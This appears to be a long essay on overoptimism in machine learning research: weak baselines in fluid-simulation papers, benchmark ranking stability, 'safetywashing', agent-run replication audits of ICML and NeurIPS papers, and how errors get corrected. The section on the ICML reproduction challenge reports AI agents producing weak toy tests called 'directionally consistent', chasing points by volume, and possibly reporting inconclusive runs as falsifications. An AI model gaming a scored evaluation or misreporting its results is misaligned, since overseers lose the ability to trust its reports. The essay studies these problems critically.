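A leaderboard at least tests every system in the same way. In an ordinary paper, the authors choose the baseline, and they can make a new method look better by choosing a weak one. *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning* (McGreivy and Hakim, 2024) measured how often this happens in research that uses neural networks to simulate fluids.

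Partial differential equations describe how quantities like speed and pressure change across space and time in fluids such as air and water. Standard programs for solving these equations, called solvers, typically divide space into a grid and calculate the flow step by step. A finer grid gives a more accurate answer but takes longer. Many researchers hope that a neural network trained on solver output can produce a good enough answer much faster.

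McGreivy and Hakim set two rules for a fair comparison:

- Compare the two methods at equal accuracy or at equal running time.
- Use a standard solver that is efficient for the equation in question.

The rule requires equal accuracy because a standard solver can also run faster if it is less accurate. Without this rule, a solver on a coarse grid could count as a thousand times faster than the same solver on a fine grid. The most-cited paper in the review, by Li and others, reported that a network called the Fourier neural operator took 0.005 seconds where a standard solver took 2.2 seconds, but the solver's answer was more accurate. McGreivy and Hakim matched the network's accuracy with a different solver on a grid of only 7 by 7 cells. This reduced the network's speed advantage from about a thousandfold to sevenfold, even though the network ran on a graphics processor and the solver ran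 on a laptop.

A fair comparison also requires an efficient standard solver. Kochkov and others found that their method was up to 80 times faster than a standard solver at equal accuracy. But another standard solver, which represents the flow as a sum of waves, was more than 80 times faster than the one they had chosen, so their method had no speed advantage over it. The same team later discovered and reported this, in one of only four papers in the review in which machine learning did worse than a standard method.

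The review covers 82 papers that compare the speed of a machine learning method with a standard solver, and 76 of them claim that the machine learning method was faster. Sixty of the 76 (79%) used a weak baseline, 14 appeared to use a strong one, and two were unclear. Papers with a strong baseline tended to report smaller gains.

McGreivy and Hakim then repeated the comparisons from ten papers with a stronger baseline.

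| Problem | Citations by July 2023 | Published result for machine learning | Result with a stronger baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flow in two dimensions | 941 | 1,000 times faster | 7 times faster |
| Transport in one dimension | 911 | 24 times faster | 10 times slower |
| Flow in two dimensions | 429 | 80 times faster | Slightly slower |
| Burgers' equation (a simple model of flow) | 382 | 4–8 times fewer unknowns to calculate | 2–4 times fewer |
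| Burgers' equation | 230 | 1,000 times faster | 10 times slower |
| Flow in two dimensions | 124 | 1,000 times faster | 7 times faster |
| Poisson's equation (used to find pressure) | 101 | Faster | 1,000 times slower |
| Burgers' and wave equations | 87 | Much faster | 1,000 times slower |
| Burgers' equation | 12 | 22–75 times faster | 4–10 times slower |
| Poisson's equation | 2 | 12 times faster | 35–500 times slower |

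The standard solver won in seven of the ten cases. These were mostly highly cited papers on simple shapes in one or two dimensions, so the proportion may not apply to the rest of the field. The citation counts show that papers with weak baselines still became influential.

The 79% depends on McGreivy and Hakim's judgment, but they gave papers the benefit of the doubt when unsure and emailed every paper's authors. They received 15 replies about 23 papers. Seven agreed with the ratings, six disagreed and two added information, and McGreivy and Hakim changed six ratings and one re-test as a result. Even if ten more of the 60 ratings were wrong, two-thirds of the papers would still have used a weak baseline.

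A network that is faster than a standard solver in a fair comparison can still take more time overall, because someone has to generate its training data and train it. If this preparation takes time C, the solver takes time t per simulation, and the network is s times faster, the network starts to save time after C / (t × (1 − 1/s)) simulations. For example, if preparation takes ten hours, the solver takes one second per simulation, and the network is seven times faster, the network saves time only after 42,000 simulations.

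### Which results the fluid papers left out

McGreivy and Hakim read the abstracts of papers that cite Kochkov and others to see how often researchers mention disappointing results. Of the 232 abstracts that reported good or bad results, 220 mentioned only good ones, 12 mentioned both, and none mentioned only bad ones. Authors use abstracts to advertise what worked, so these counts alone don't show that they hid anything. But some papers gave running times for some equations and not for others, and three papers compared the new method with a weaker baseline in the abstract than in the results or appendix.

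McGreivy and Hakim also looked at physics-informed neural networks, which learn to satisfy an equation directly. Specialists know that on most problems these networks take hours or days, while a standard solver takes minutes at most. Of 60 papers that used the networks to simulate fluids, only seven reported their speed relative to a standard solver, and only five did so in the abstract. By contrast, 61 of the 76 papers that claimed to beat a standard solver said so in the abstract.

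That contrast is weaker evidence than it looks, because the review chose those 76 papers for comparing speeds, a condition the papers on physics-informed networks did not have to meet. Of the seven that did report speed, five put it in the abstract, a share close to that of the winning papers. The stronger evidence is that the other 53 did not report speed. The researchers had run a standard solver to check their network's accuracy, so they almost certainly knew how much faster the solver was.

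McGreivy and Hakim blame incentives only in part for weak baselines. Machine learning researchers often don't know which solver is best for a given equation, and even specialists find it hard to predict. Numerical analysts, who design the solvers, care more about their theoretical properties than about ranking them by speed. Better incentives would not supply this knowledge. But it takes little expertise to see that the speed of a rough solution should not be compared with that of a precise one, and McGreivy and Hakim attribute this mistake more to a general bias toward positive results than to a lack of knowledge. They add that people who build a career on machine learning for science have an interest in its success.

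The 79% may be unusually high even for machine learning. In fluid simulation the rival methods come from another discipline, whereas a team that builds image classifiers usually competes with other neural networks, which it knows well. The review also leaves out weather, solid materials and quantum mechanics. Still, researchers in any subfield can tune their own method more than the baseline. McGreivy and Hakim cite reviews that found weak baselines in medical machine learning, and a survey by Kapoor and Narayanan that collected evidence of reproducibility problems from 17 fields. The survey covers various kinds of problems, so it can't show how common weak baselines are. Yang and Chen's 2026 audit of language models concerns noise rather than baselines, but it also found that many claims of superiority lacked support.

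### The case for benchmarks

Among other remedies, McGreivy and Hakim propose that scientists use challenge problems with clear scoring as benchmarks, as the CASP contest does for protein structure prediction. If anyone can check the answers, and everyone agrees on the baseline or none is needed, researchers have fewer ways to make their own method look better than it is.

Shared tests also let outsiders catch mistakes. Singh and colleagues drew most of their data from votes Arena had published, and Yang and Chen used the Open LLM Leaderboard's question-by-question results. If each company had tested its models on private questions, outsiders could have shown very little.

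Critics say that benchmarks narrow research, reward gaming and encourage researchers to build systems that exploit quirks of the test data. Hardt (2025) acknowledges these criticisms in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, but argues that benchmark rankings are often reliable even when the scores are not.

The best-known evidence is *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), in which Benjamin Recht and others built new test sets for ImageNet, a benchmark researchers had used for years. If researchers had merely been fitting their classifiers to the old test photographs, the ranking should have changed substantially on new ones. On one version of the new test, the top 11 classifiers scored 0.5 to 0.8 points lower, but none moved more than one place in the ranking.

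A more demanding test used ImageNot, a dataset of noisy web material that matches ImageNet only in size. Researchers retrained the main network designs of the ImageNet era on it from scratch and got the same ranking as on ImageNet, according to *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, a Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems article about Hardt's work. The article therefore calls rankings, rather than scores, the main scientific product of benchmarks.

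*Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* (2025) accepts the evidence that rankings are stable, but points out that this holds only when all the models learned from the same data. Companies train their language models on different data, so a ranking of chatbots may be less dependable than a ranking of ImageNet classifiers.

Some newer benchmarks do produce fairly stable rankings. *STRABLE* (2026), which tests methods for analyzing tables of data, estimates that 7% of model pairs would change order between two independent sets of 54 datasets. *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (2026) reports similar agreement between its public and held-out tasks. Both checks use new tasks of the same kind, so they do not show how well the rankings would carry over to other kinds of work.

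A ranking can be stable overall and still leave first place in doubt, which matters because a paper that claims the state of the art is claiming first place. The benchmark for AI agents ranks 25 entries, and its level of agreement implies that about 20 of the 300 pairs change order on the held-back tasks. If most of these reversals are between neighbors, the ranking as a whole could be sound but give little guidance on which entry is best. That would fit Yang and Chen's finding that neighboring models are usually too close to tell apart.

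Rankings also conceal weaknesses that all the systems share. If every mole classifier relied on rulers in the test photographs, removing the rulers could lower all the scores and leave the order unchanged. A researcher who looked only at the ranking would miss this drop, which would be a serious problem for a hospital using any of the classifiers.

### Safety benchmarks that track general ability

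A higher score on a safety benchmark may only mean that a model is more capable. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) is named for the practice of presenting gains in general ability as progress on safety, which people may do on purpose or by mistake.

To test how easily this could happen, Ren and colleagues gathered the scores of 26 chat models on 12 benchmarks of general ability, including tests of mathematics, medical knowledge and common sense. They used principal component analysis, a standard technique, to find the weighted combination of scores on which the models differed most. This combination explained about 71% of the variation, and they used it as each model's capability score. They then calculated how closely the ranking by capability matched the ranking on various safety benchmarks, where 100% would be a perfect match.

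Many of the safety benchmarks correlated closely with general capability. The correlation was 78.7% for MT-Bench, a set of 80 conversations that researchers often used to measure alignment with human preferences, and 62.1% for Chatbot Arena, which some also treated as an alignment benchmark. Pairs of general capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5% with each other. Scores on MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena also rose with the amount of computing power that developers had used for training.

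These figures are imprecise because they come from only 26 models. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 57% to 90% for MT-Bench and from about 30% to 80% for Arena, and models from the same developer are not really independent. A benchmark that correlates strongly with general capability can still be useful. If more accurate mole classifiers also cope better with blurred photographs, patients benefit. But a company could raise its "safety" score on such a benchmark just by building a larger model, without learning anything about how its models fail. Ren and colleagues recommend reporting every new safety benchmark's correlation with general capability. They caution that a low correlation does not prove that a benchmark is good, since a test that measures nothing useful could have one too.

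In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran a broader study with 53 models and 56 benchmarks, 39 of them on safety. They grouped benchmarks by what each was supposed to measure and checked whether benchmarks in the same group ranked the models similarly. Safety benchmarks in the same group often agreed only weakly. Some may be faulty, or their designers may have defined "bias" or "refusal" in different but reasonable ways. Benchmarks with the same format, such as multiple choice, sometimes agreed more closely than benchmarks on the same subject.

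In one of their examples, rankings by accuracy on BBQ, a benchmark meant to measure bias, resembled rankings on reasoning tests more than rankings on other bias tests. According to Desai and colleagues, BBQ accuracy is often the only measure of bias that companies report when they release a model. A company could therefore report progress on bias when its model had mainly become better at reasoning.

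Companies also gain more from selective reporting when safety benchmarks agree weakly, by the same arithmetic that applies to variants of a model. Suppose a company tests an average model on ten safety benchmarks and advertises only the best result. If the correlation between benchmarks were 0.9, that result would be about half a standard deviation above average. At a correlation of 0.2, it would be 1.4 standard deviations above average, better than about nine models in ten.

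## What replication attempts find, and what happens to corrections

Readers can't tell a lucky or selectively reported result from a sound one until someone repeats the work. Reported success rates for replication range from about two-thirds of papers to fewer than one in ten. Much of that spread comes from differences in what researchers repeated and what they counted as success.

### Rebuilding methods, and an error that rebuilding can miss

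Edward Raff, a machine learning researcher, tried to implement the methods in 255 papers without using the authors' code and succeeded with 162 (64%). He reported the results in 2019 and describes them in *Quantifying Independently Reproducible Machine Learning*, published in The Gradient. He called these reproductions, but they were replications because he wrote the programs himself. The field has not settled on definitions for these terms. *What Do Machine Learning Researchers Mean by "Reproducible"?* (2024) reviewed 101 papers on scientific rigor in AI and sorted them under eight headings, including separate ones for repeatability, reproducibility and replicability.

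An attempt like Raff's tests whether a paper contains enough detail for readers to rebuild its method. When he failed, the paper might have left out a setting, the result might have been wrong, or he might have made a mistake. He chose papers that interested him, so his 64% success rate is not an estimate for the whole field. He recorded 26 features of each paper, including how intimidating it looked, to see which were associated with successful replication. The number of authors was not significantly associated with it.

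A method can work as described and still owe its score to a faulty experiment. Kapoor and Narayanan's 2023 survey of 17 fields examines data leakage, in which information about the test cases gets into the training. If the mole team's training and test photographs showed the same patients, anyone who reran its code would get 90.4% again and notice nothing wrong.

Kapoor and Narayanan collected reviews in which specialists had already found leakage, affecting 294 papers in total. This count shows that the problem is widespread, but it can't be converted to a rate because nobody knows how many sound papers the same fields produced.

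Kapoor and Narayanan examined 12 papers on predicting civil wars. Four reported that complex models, such as random forests (which combine many decision trees), clearly outperformed logistic regression, a decades-old statistical method. All four had leakage. In one, the researchers had filled in missing values using the training and test data together. In another, the model's inputs included close stand-ins for the outcome it was supposed to predict. Once Kapoor and Narayanan corrected the errors, the complex models did not perform substantially better than logistic regression. They could discover this only by working through the data and code, so researchers who share both are more likely to be corrected than those who don't.

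### Running the authors' own code

In July 2026 SAI, a company co-founded by the University of Chicago computer scientist Chenhao Tan, used AI agents to audit all 168 papers that ICML had chosen for talks. The agents downloaded each paper's code, models and data, ran the experiments, and compared the output with what the paper reported. *OpenAI研究员：我们都不读论文了* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, describes the results.

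SAI completed reruns of 105 papers. It reproduced more than 40% of the claims in 34 of them and more than 80% in only eight. For the median paper, it reproduced 28% to 30% of the claims. That rose to between 42% and 50% when SAI excluded experiments that it had not run, had stopped early, or lacked the hardware for, so part of the shortfall came from the limits of the audit. 程浅 (2026), in *AI倒查论文100年！99.2%的顶刊都有问题*, gives the same counts of 34 and eight, but out of 92 papers with at least five checkable claims. Either way, SAI reproduced more than 80% of the claims in fewer than 9% of the papers. 程浅 also describes the other 58 papers as impossible to reproduce, which overstates the result, since SAI may have reproduced up to 40% of the claims in each.

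The common problems were code that would not run, missing files, incomplete instructions and outdated software. Four papers depended on models that are no longer available, so nobody can repeat those experiments. A few problems were more serious. One paper's main claimed advantage was that its method trained only 0.77% of a model's parameters, but the released version had trained 6.31%.

A second audit sampled papers at random instead of choosing the most celebrated ones. In *Evaluating the evidence trace of NeurIPS 2025 contributions with agentic code auditing*, Iversen, Nasri and colleagues used an agent to check 100 empirical NeurIPS papers against their code. The agent could retrieve code for only 87. In those, it found 609 discrepancies, a median of seven per paper, and rated 388 of them medium or high severity. Just 8% of the papers had code that the agent could find for every result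 it traced.

Eleven machine learning researchers then checked 120 of the agent's findings and judged 1.7% to be wrong and 10% to be wrong or trivial. Most of the discrepancies the agent found were gaps in the code or mismatches between the code and the paper's description of it. These prevent a reader from verifying the result, but the result may still be true.

These figures don't show that machine learning is worse than other sciences. *What We Learned from Trying to Reproduce Psychological Science* (Brodeur, Abdul Baki and Fazio, 2026) reports on 64 articles from a leading psychology journal. Teams could fully reproduce 58.2% of the articles when they started from the authors' final dataset, and 28.4% when they started from the raw data. The rate for the same articles roughly halved because the teams had to repeat more of the work. The equivalent in machine learning is the difference between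 scoring a released classifier and retraining it from scratch.

### The ICML reproduction challenge

The largest replication effort so far ran from 15 July to 2 August 2026. Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and AlphaXiv, a website for discussing papers, invited anyone with a coding agent to test the papers accepted at ICML that year.

Hugging Face's *Reproducing ICML 2026* instructs each agent to read a paper and create a logbook with a separate page for each major claim. For the mole paper, one claim would be the 0.4-point gain in accuracy. The agent first runs the code on a small scale to check that it works. It then runs at least one substantial experiment for every claim where this is feasible, and records the command, the output, the hardware and how the scale compares with the original. If the authors released no code, the agent has to write its own, so the challenge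 mixes reproductions with replications.

If the agent can't run the real experiment, it may run a reduced version, but it must label that version "toy" and explain why it couldn't run the real one. It may also replace a commercial model with a similar open one if the commercial model isn't the subject of the research. This substitution, if documented, does not make the test a toy.

An automated judge, the language model GLM-5.2, then read each published logbook and gave a verdict on every claim. According to a commenter's reconstruction of the leaderboard, posted under an announcement by the provisional runner-up, ProCreations, verified and falsified claims each earned two points, toy results earned one, and inconclusive results earned none. Hugging Face's *ICML 2026 Agent Repro* (2026) lists $4,000 in computing credits as the main prizes, including $500 for the best falsification or negative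 result. The organizers checked the winners' logbooks themselves and did not rely on points alone.

Abid's *What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML* describes an effort in which 1,221 participants produced 6,816 logbooks in 19 days. They covered 2,226 papers, about a third of those accepted. Of these papers, 51% had at least one verified claim, and 266 were fully reproduced. At least one claim was falsified or contested in 23%, and independent teams reached conflicting results on 242.

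| What the testers did | Papers tested | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Wrote new code from the paper | 255, chosen by one researcher | 64% worked |
| Had agents run the authors' code | 105 chosen for talks at ICML 2026 | 8% had more than 80% of their claims reproduced |
| Had an agent compare the code with the paper | 100 random papers from NeurIPS 2025 | 8% had code for every result traced |
| Had agents test each major claim, sometimes on a small scale | 2,226 from ICML 2026, chosen by participants | 12% fully reproduced |

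Some of the falsifications exposed real errors. Abid lists a flawed theorem about robustness, counterexamples that appear only when experiments run longer than the original ones, and a paper whose code minimized a different quantity from the one in its theory. In another case, padding (filler that makes texts equally long) distorted the evaluation. Several authors confirmed the problems and began to correct their papers.

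### Why these are not failure rates

Many of the papers that were not fully reproduced in the challenge had claims on which the evidence was inconclusive, often because materials were missing or the test was too small. The results do not show that 23% of ICML papers are wrong, or that 88% fail to reproduce.

Many of the tests were small because computing is expensive. Hugging Face's *Reproducing ICML 2026* (2026) offered $20 in computing credit to each of the first 750 participants who asked, and all the credit was gone by the third day. According to 机器之心, SAI estimates that the median cost of fully rerunning an ICML talk paper is about $8,900. Seventeen of the 105 would cost more than $100,000, and the most expensive would cost nearly $2.2 million.

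A small test can easily contradict a true claim. Suppose an agent tests the mole team's two classifiers on 200 photographs instead of 10,000, and the new one is truly 0.4 points better. The standard error of the difference is then about three points, so the new classifier would score lower than the old one about 45% of the time. Such a test is inconclusive, but a careless agent could report it as a falsification or a confirmation of the claim.

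Some toy tests had little to do with the claims being tested. One participant's logbook, *ICML 2026 Open Reproduction Challenge*, is about a method that is supposed to use less memory. For the test, a commercial chatbot model answered ten mathematics problems, twice each. The model solved 30% of them, and the participant called the result "directionally consistent" with the paper. A second logbook from the same participant reuses the test and includes an estimate of how many points it will earn.

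The 23% also depends on how the challenge counted papers, since one falsified claim was enough to include a paper. Each paper had about three logbooks, and each logbook covered about five claims, so there were roughly 16 verdicts per paper. If just 1.6% of verdicts were mistaken falsifications, and the mistakes fell at random, 23% of papers would have at least one even if every claim were true. Assuming that every claim was true is extreme, since authors have confirmed some of the errors found in their papers. But the 23% can't be interpreted without knowing how often the judge was wrong, and the same arithmetic inflates the 51% of papers with at least one verified claim.

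The commenter who rebuilt the leaderboard found direct evidence that verdicts were unstable. In 405 cases, the same claim from the same paper had been both verified and falsified. ProCreations had falsified 267 claims, 142 of which at least one other participant had verified in a logbook.

One of these concerned a mathematical result about a quantity α, stated for a range that includes the endpoint 2/3. ProCreations tested the endpoint and found that the result failed there. Another participant tested four values inside the range, attributed a failure at 0.66 to slow convergence, and was graded "verified". The judge had graded each logbook on the evidence it contained. ProCreations ran the better test, as the commenter says, but if the result holds everywhere else, the authors may only need to exclude that endpoint. The leaderboard counted the endpoint failure the same as the failure of a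 paper's central claim.

Abid adds that reviewers of the logbooks later disproved some of the falsifications. The public board won't reflect later work, because Hugging Face (2026) froze all verdicts at the deadline and does not judge logbooks updated afterward.

The agents themselves may also be at fault. 黄小艺 (2026), in *复现论文，10 个模型集体"翻车"！PaperBenchX 找到了 AI 科研的卡点*, reports that ten models did badly on PaperBenchX, a test of reproducing papers. Specialized training helps. Hughes (2026), in *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research*, describes Faraday, a fairly small model that learned to replicate papers and outperformed Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 on papers it had not trained on. An automated judge scored that comparison too, but its scores agreed with human assessments.

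Automated checks that only read papers give still higher figures. 程浅 describes a checker built on GPT-5 that flagged at least one objective error in 99.2% of the AI papers it examined, and an average of 4.7 per paper. More than half of the errors were in mathematics or formulas, and many would make no difference to a reader. About 31% of NeurIPS papers and 24% of ICLR papers had a flagged error that might affect how to interpret the results.

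### What cheap replication does to the incentive

The challenge awarded the same points for agreeing with a paper as for refuting it, which removed one of the usual reasons to hope for a particular outcome. The provisional winner earned 8% of its points from falsifications, and the runner-up earned 14%. The difference in their total scores came from toy and inconclusive results, so the runner-up lost no points by refuting papers more often.

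But equal points for every claim reward volume. The winner published 363 logbooks in 19 days, about 19 a day. Working out why a method fails might take a person a week, yet it earned the same two points as a number that an agent had checked in an hour. The incentive is like the one facing Holmstrom and Milgrom's contractor, with claims checked in place of punctuality. The organizers seem to have recognized the danger, since they judged the $500 prize for the best falsification on a single high-quality logbook. The leaders did not win their places through toy tests, of which the winner had three and the runner-up 43.

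Agents could make failure studies much more attractive to a researcher choosing a project. Suppose they cut the failure study in the earlier invented example from nine months to three, but the method paper only from six to four, because checking existing work is easier to automate than inventing something. If the chances of acceptance stayed the same, the failure study would yield 1.5 accepted papers per year of work, close to the method paper's 1.7.

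Those chances would probably fall. If anyone can test a claim in an afternoon, reviewers will be less impressed by the test. NeurIPS accepted 16 papers for its 2026 reproducibility track, while the ICML challenge produced 6,816 logbooks in under three weeks. Most logbooks are far below the standard of a conference paper, but even the best 5% would be more than 300. Researchers will probably still get credit for the work that agents do badly. Abid says that people are still needed to spot flawed assumptions, interpret how a system behaves over long runs, and assess results that are not numerical.

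Agents also reduce the cost of labor much more than the cost of computing. A full rerun that needs $100,000 worth of processors still needs them even if an agent runs it. Replication will therefore become cheap first for small experiments and theorems, and last for the largest models.

Authors may respond in harmful ways, but they may also respond helpfully by checking their own work. Automated reviewers have become much better at finding errors. In an economics study, *Verifying the Verifiers*, Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott (2026) found that the best models' detection rate on policy research papers with a single error rose from about 30% to 99% in 18 months. The price of catching half the errors fell about ninetyfold in a year. An author who can find a mistake for a few dollars before submission has good reason to do so, and Iversen and colleagues designed their auditing tool partly for that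 purpose.

The harmful response to these audits is to release less. Papers without code escape this kind of scrutiny, as 机器之心 notes, and only 104 of the 168 ICML talk papers had released theirs. Unless reviewers hold missing code against a paper, better auditing tools make openness riskier. Such tools could call much of the openly shared work into question, judging by results in economics. Schwartz, Andrews and Shapiro (2026), in *An LLM Workflow That Reproduces, Improves, and Extends Published Economics Research*, ran an automated check on 4,452 published sets of data and code and flagged discrepancies in 3,460 articles or their appendices. Many of the discrepancies may be minor, but the researchers involved may still have to explain them, which they could have avoided by sharing nothing.

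For authors who exaggerate knowingly, detection matters only if something happens afterward.

### What happens when a critic finds an error

Very little often happens after someone points out errors in a machine learning paper, according to Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) in *Position: Machine Learning Conferences Should Establish a "Refutations and Critiques" Track*. They collected cases in which researchers had publicly disputed well-known papers. They admit that their evidence is partly anecdotal and that each story probably has two sides. Several of them also wrote critiques that the paper cites.

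One case concerns dataset condensation, which replaces a large training set with a small synthetic one. Dong and others argued that models trained this way perform well and protect the privacy of the people in the original data. For the mole classifier, this would mean that nobody could tell from the finished model whether a particular patient's photograph had been used to train it. ICML gave the paper an outstanding paper award in 2022. The same year, Carlini and others reported problems that the reviewers and award committee had missed. They found that the method protected privacy no better than a naive baseline and performed worse than a standard technique. They also found that the proof assumed something stronger than its conclusion, which makes the theorem empty.

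The dispute over model collapse is mainly about assumptions. Shumailov and others reported in *Nature* in 2024 that AI models deteriorate when they are trained on the output of earlier models. Gerstgrasser and others answered that this happens because each new model in those experiments is trained only on the output of the one before it. In practice, developers keep the old data and add to it, and models trained this way show little or no decline.

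Suppose each generation estimates an average from a fixed number of samples drawn around the previous generation's estimate. If it discards all earlier samples, the errors add up, and the variance after n generations is n times that of the first estimate. If it pools its samples with all the earlier ones, the new error at generation i moves the estimate by only 1/i as much, so the variance is 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n² times that of the first estimate. After ten generations, the variance is ten times the original with discarding and 1.55 times with pooling. With pooling, it stays below 1.65 times the original however many generations follow.

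Shumailov and others had partly addressed this point by also running a version that kept 10% of the original data, for which they reported only minor deterioration. An earlier paper by Alemohammad and others had predicted decline only where models lack enough fresh real data. Schaeffer and colleagues themselves treat this as a dispute about which assumptions are realistic rather than a mistake, so no correction would settle it, and readers still need to find the papers on both sides.

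It can be hard to find out that a published result could not be reproduced. Doc2Vec, a 2014 method by Le and Mikolov for turning documents into lists of numbers, has nearly 14,000 citations. Mikolov has since said publicly that the results his co-author obtained could not be reproduced. Anyone who wanted to learn this had to piece it together from comments scattered across the internet, until Raff and a colleague did so in a 2023 paper.

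Even a published critique may attract little attention. In 2019 Ilyas and others argued that adversarial examples fool classifiers because the altered images contain real patterns that people can't see. Nakkiran showed in the online journal *Distill* that some adversarial examples contain no such patterns and only exploit errors in the network. His article has 2% as many citations as the original. In a reply in *Distill*, Ilyas and others accepted his finding and said it was compatible with their theory, which didn't require every adversarial example to be of one kind. The citation gap overstates any neglect, because a short comment that refines a theory normally has far fewer citations than the theory.

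Other criticism never becomes a paper. Liu and others proposed a new optimizer, the procedure that adjusts a network during training, and reported that it beat a widely used one. A researcher named Jordan found that they had tuned the older optimizer badly. He described the problem on Twitter but didn't write a paper, because he believed the research community would not value one. This is one person's judgment, but it is the clearest case Schaeffer and colleagues give of incentives discouraging the publication of a failure study that was essentially done.

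Conferences sometimes welcome criticism of a whole line of research. Agarwal and others re-examined more than 16 prominent publications on deep reinforcement learning, in which neural networks learn by trial and error, and found that many algorithms were not the improvements their authors had reported. The paper won an outstanding paper award at NeurIPS in 2021. Schaeffer and colleagues cite it to show how late such criticism can come, since some of the work it examined was six years old.

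### Why conferences rarely correct or retract

Journal editors stay in office after an article appears and can attach a correction or retract the article against its authors' wishes, while conference program chairs select one year's papers and then hand over to someone else. Schaeffer and colleagues found no provision in the 2025 NeurIPS guides for compelling authors to withdraw an accepted paper. Authors seldom withdraw one voluntarily, even when they acknowledge a mistake. The largest conferences also generally have no procedure for attaching a correction, whether from the authors or from someone else.

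ICLR comes closest, because anyone may comment publicly on a submission during review. These comments have little force. Schaeffer used one to argue that a paper submitted to ICLR 2025 had suppressed contradictory evidence. The area chair recommended rejection, but someone more senior overruled the decision, and the conference selected the paper for special recognition. The researchers he accused would presumably give a different account, and no independent expert has ruled on the accusation.

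Stricter reviewing would not remove the need for corrections. Reviewers have a few weeks, and in Schaeffer and colleagues' experience, finding a deep flaw and showing that it matters takes much longer. Agents may shorten that time, but someone would still have to decide which accusations are right. If the organizers of the ICML challenge had referred every paper with a falsified or contested claim to the conference, ICML would have had to investigate about 500 papers, some because of falsifications that later turned out to be wrong. It would also have needed rules on the burden of proof and the authors' right to reply. Schaeffer and colleagues propose publishing refutations as papers in a separate track, which avoids giving anyone the power to retract.

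Correction currently depends on the goodwill of the people who made the mistake. Smaldino helped write the replication that exposed a programming error in his own simulation, and Kochkov's team reported that a better solver eliminated their method's advantage. These researchers gave up some credit for their results, although the system would have let them keep it.

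## Model access, company funding and research published outside conferences

Most of the errors described so far were found because outsiders had the code, the data, or an equation that anyone can solve. Nobody outside OpenAI can inspect people's conversations with ChatGPT in the same way. Failure research may therefore depend less on reviewers than on the companies that have the most advanced models, the records of how people use them, and the money for large experiments.

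### What companies and universities publish

Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, compared papers on generative AI, the kind that produces text or images, from five companies and six American universities. The companies were Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The team searched a publication database for terms such as "language model", added research from Anthropic's and OpenAI's websites, and used an OpenAI model to help pick out papers on safety and reliability. It reports 9,439 papers from January 2020 to March 2025, of which 1,178 qualified. (The true total may be 8,261, since the larger figure seems to count the safety papers twice.)

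Strauss and colleagues divided credit for each paper among its authors' institutions and found that safety and reliability made up 16% of company papers and 12% of university papers. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each had more citations for this work than any of the six universities. But most of the companies' influence came from alignment and from testing models before release, which also help them build better products.

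The team then searched titles and abstracts for words linked to risks in everyday use. The percentages below are shares of each group's generative AI papers.

| Risk area | Company papers | University papers |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 9 (0.6%) | 53 (1.5%) |
| Misinformation | 8 (0.5%) | 53 (1.5%) |
| Finance | 9 (0.6%) | 36 (1.0%) |
| Factual and coding errors | 24 (1.6%) | 28 (0.8%) |
| Influence on users' behavior | 6 (0.4%) | 16 (0.4%) |
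| Advertising and hiring | 5 (0.3%) | 16 (0.4%) |

Together with two smaller categories, these areas made up 4% of company papers and 6% of university papers. Companies neglected medicine and misinformation more than universities did, but they devoted twice as large a share of their papers to factual and coding errors, which customers notice.

These figures are rough because they rely on keywords. A paper on chatbots that misdiagnose patients would not count as medical unless it mentioned hospitals, clinicians or health insurance. The keywords can also overcount, because only 26% of the medical papers were about safety, and a paper can mention hospitals without studying a system in use.

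Still, the database includes most preprints, which no reviewer has to approve. If few papers study deployed systems even there, rejection by reviewers can't be the main reason. Researchers either did not do the work or did not write it up, although some may have decided not to because they expected reviewers to dislike it.

### What outsiders cannot see

Strauss and colleagues list four kinds of information that only the companies have: logs of users' conversations, reports of safety incidents, the data and methods used to adjust models, and the results of internal tests. Without the logs, an outsider can't complete even Yu and colleagues' simple estimate of how often a problem arises in practice. Anyone with an account can measure a chatbot's refusal rate by sending requests, but they need records of what users ask to find out how common those requests are, and the public collections of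 conversations are old or lack detail.

A commercial chatbot combines a model with filters, search tools and hidden instructions, so a tester who gets a dangerous answer will find it hard to tell whether the model or a filter was at fault. Strauss and colleagues found only four papers on how companies moderate and filter their systems.

Companies have reasons to keep their logs private, including lawsuits, competition and user privacy. Strauss and colleagues propose different levels of access. Academics would receive small, privacy-protected samples, accredited auditors would see more under confidentiality agreements, and regulators could demand whatever they needed.

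### Terms of use and protection for testers

To find out how often a chatbot gives advice on weapons, a researcher may have to send it thousands of forbidden requests. The company may mistake this for abuse and close the account. The Federation of American Scientists argued in a policy proposal that leading companies' terms of service prohibit safety research, although such companies had promised the White House in July 2023 to encourage outsiders to find and report problems.

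In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Longpre and others asked companies to promise not to sue researchers or close their accounts if the researchers test in good faith and follow established rules for reporting flaws. They also wanted someone outside the company to judge good faith. According to the Knight First Amendment Institute's version of the proposal, some companies already protected people who looked for security holes, but not people who studied harmful or untrustworthy answers. In March 2024, more than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter calling for such protection. Almost a year later, Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025) reported that no major developer offered comprehensive protection.

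It is unclear how many studies the terms of use have prevented, because a researcher who drops a project for fear of losing an account leaves no record. In October 2024 the US government refused to exempt AI testers from a copyright law against breaking digital locks. One reason, according to HackerOne's *A Partial Victory for AI Researchers*, was too little evidence that the law deterred them. IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption* (2024) reports that the Copyright Office also considered the research outside the law's scope. Supporters of the exemption took some comfort from this clarification that their testing methods did not break that law.

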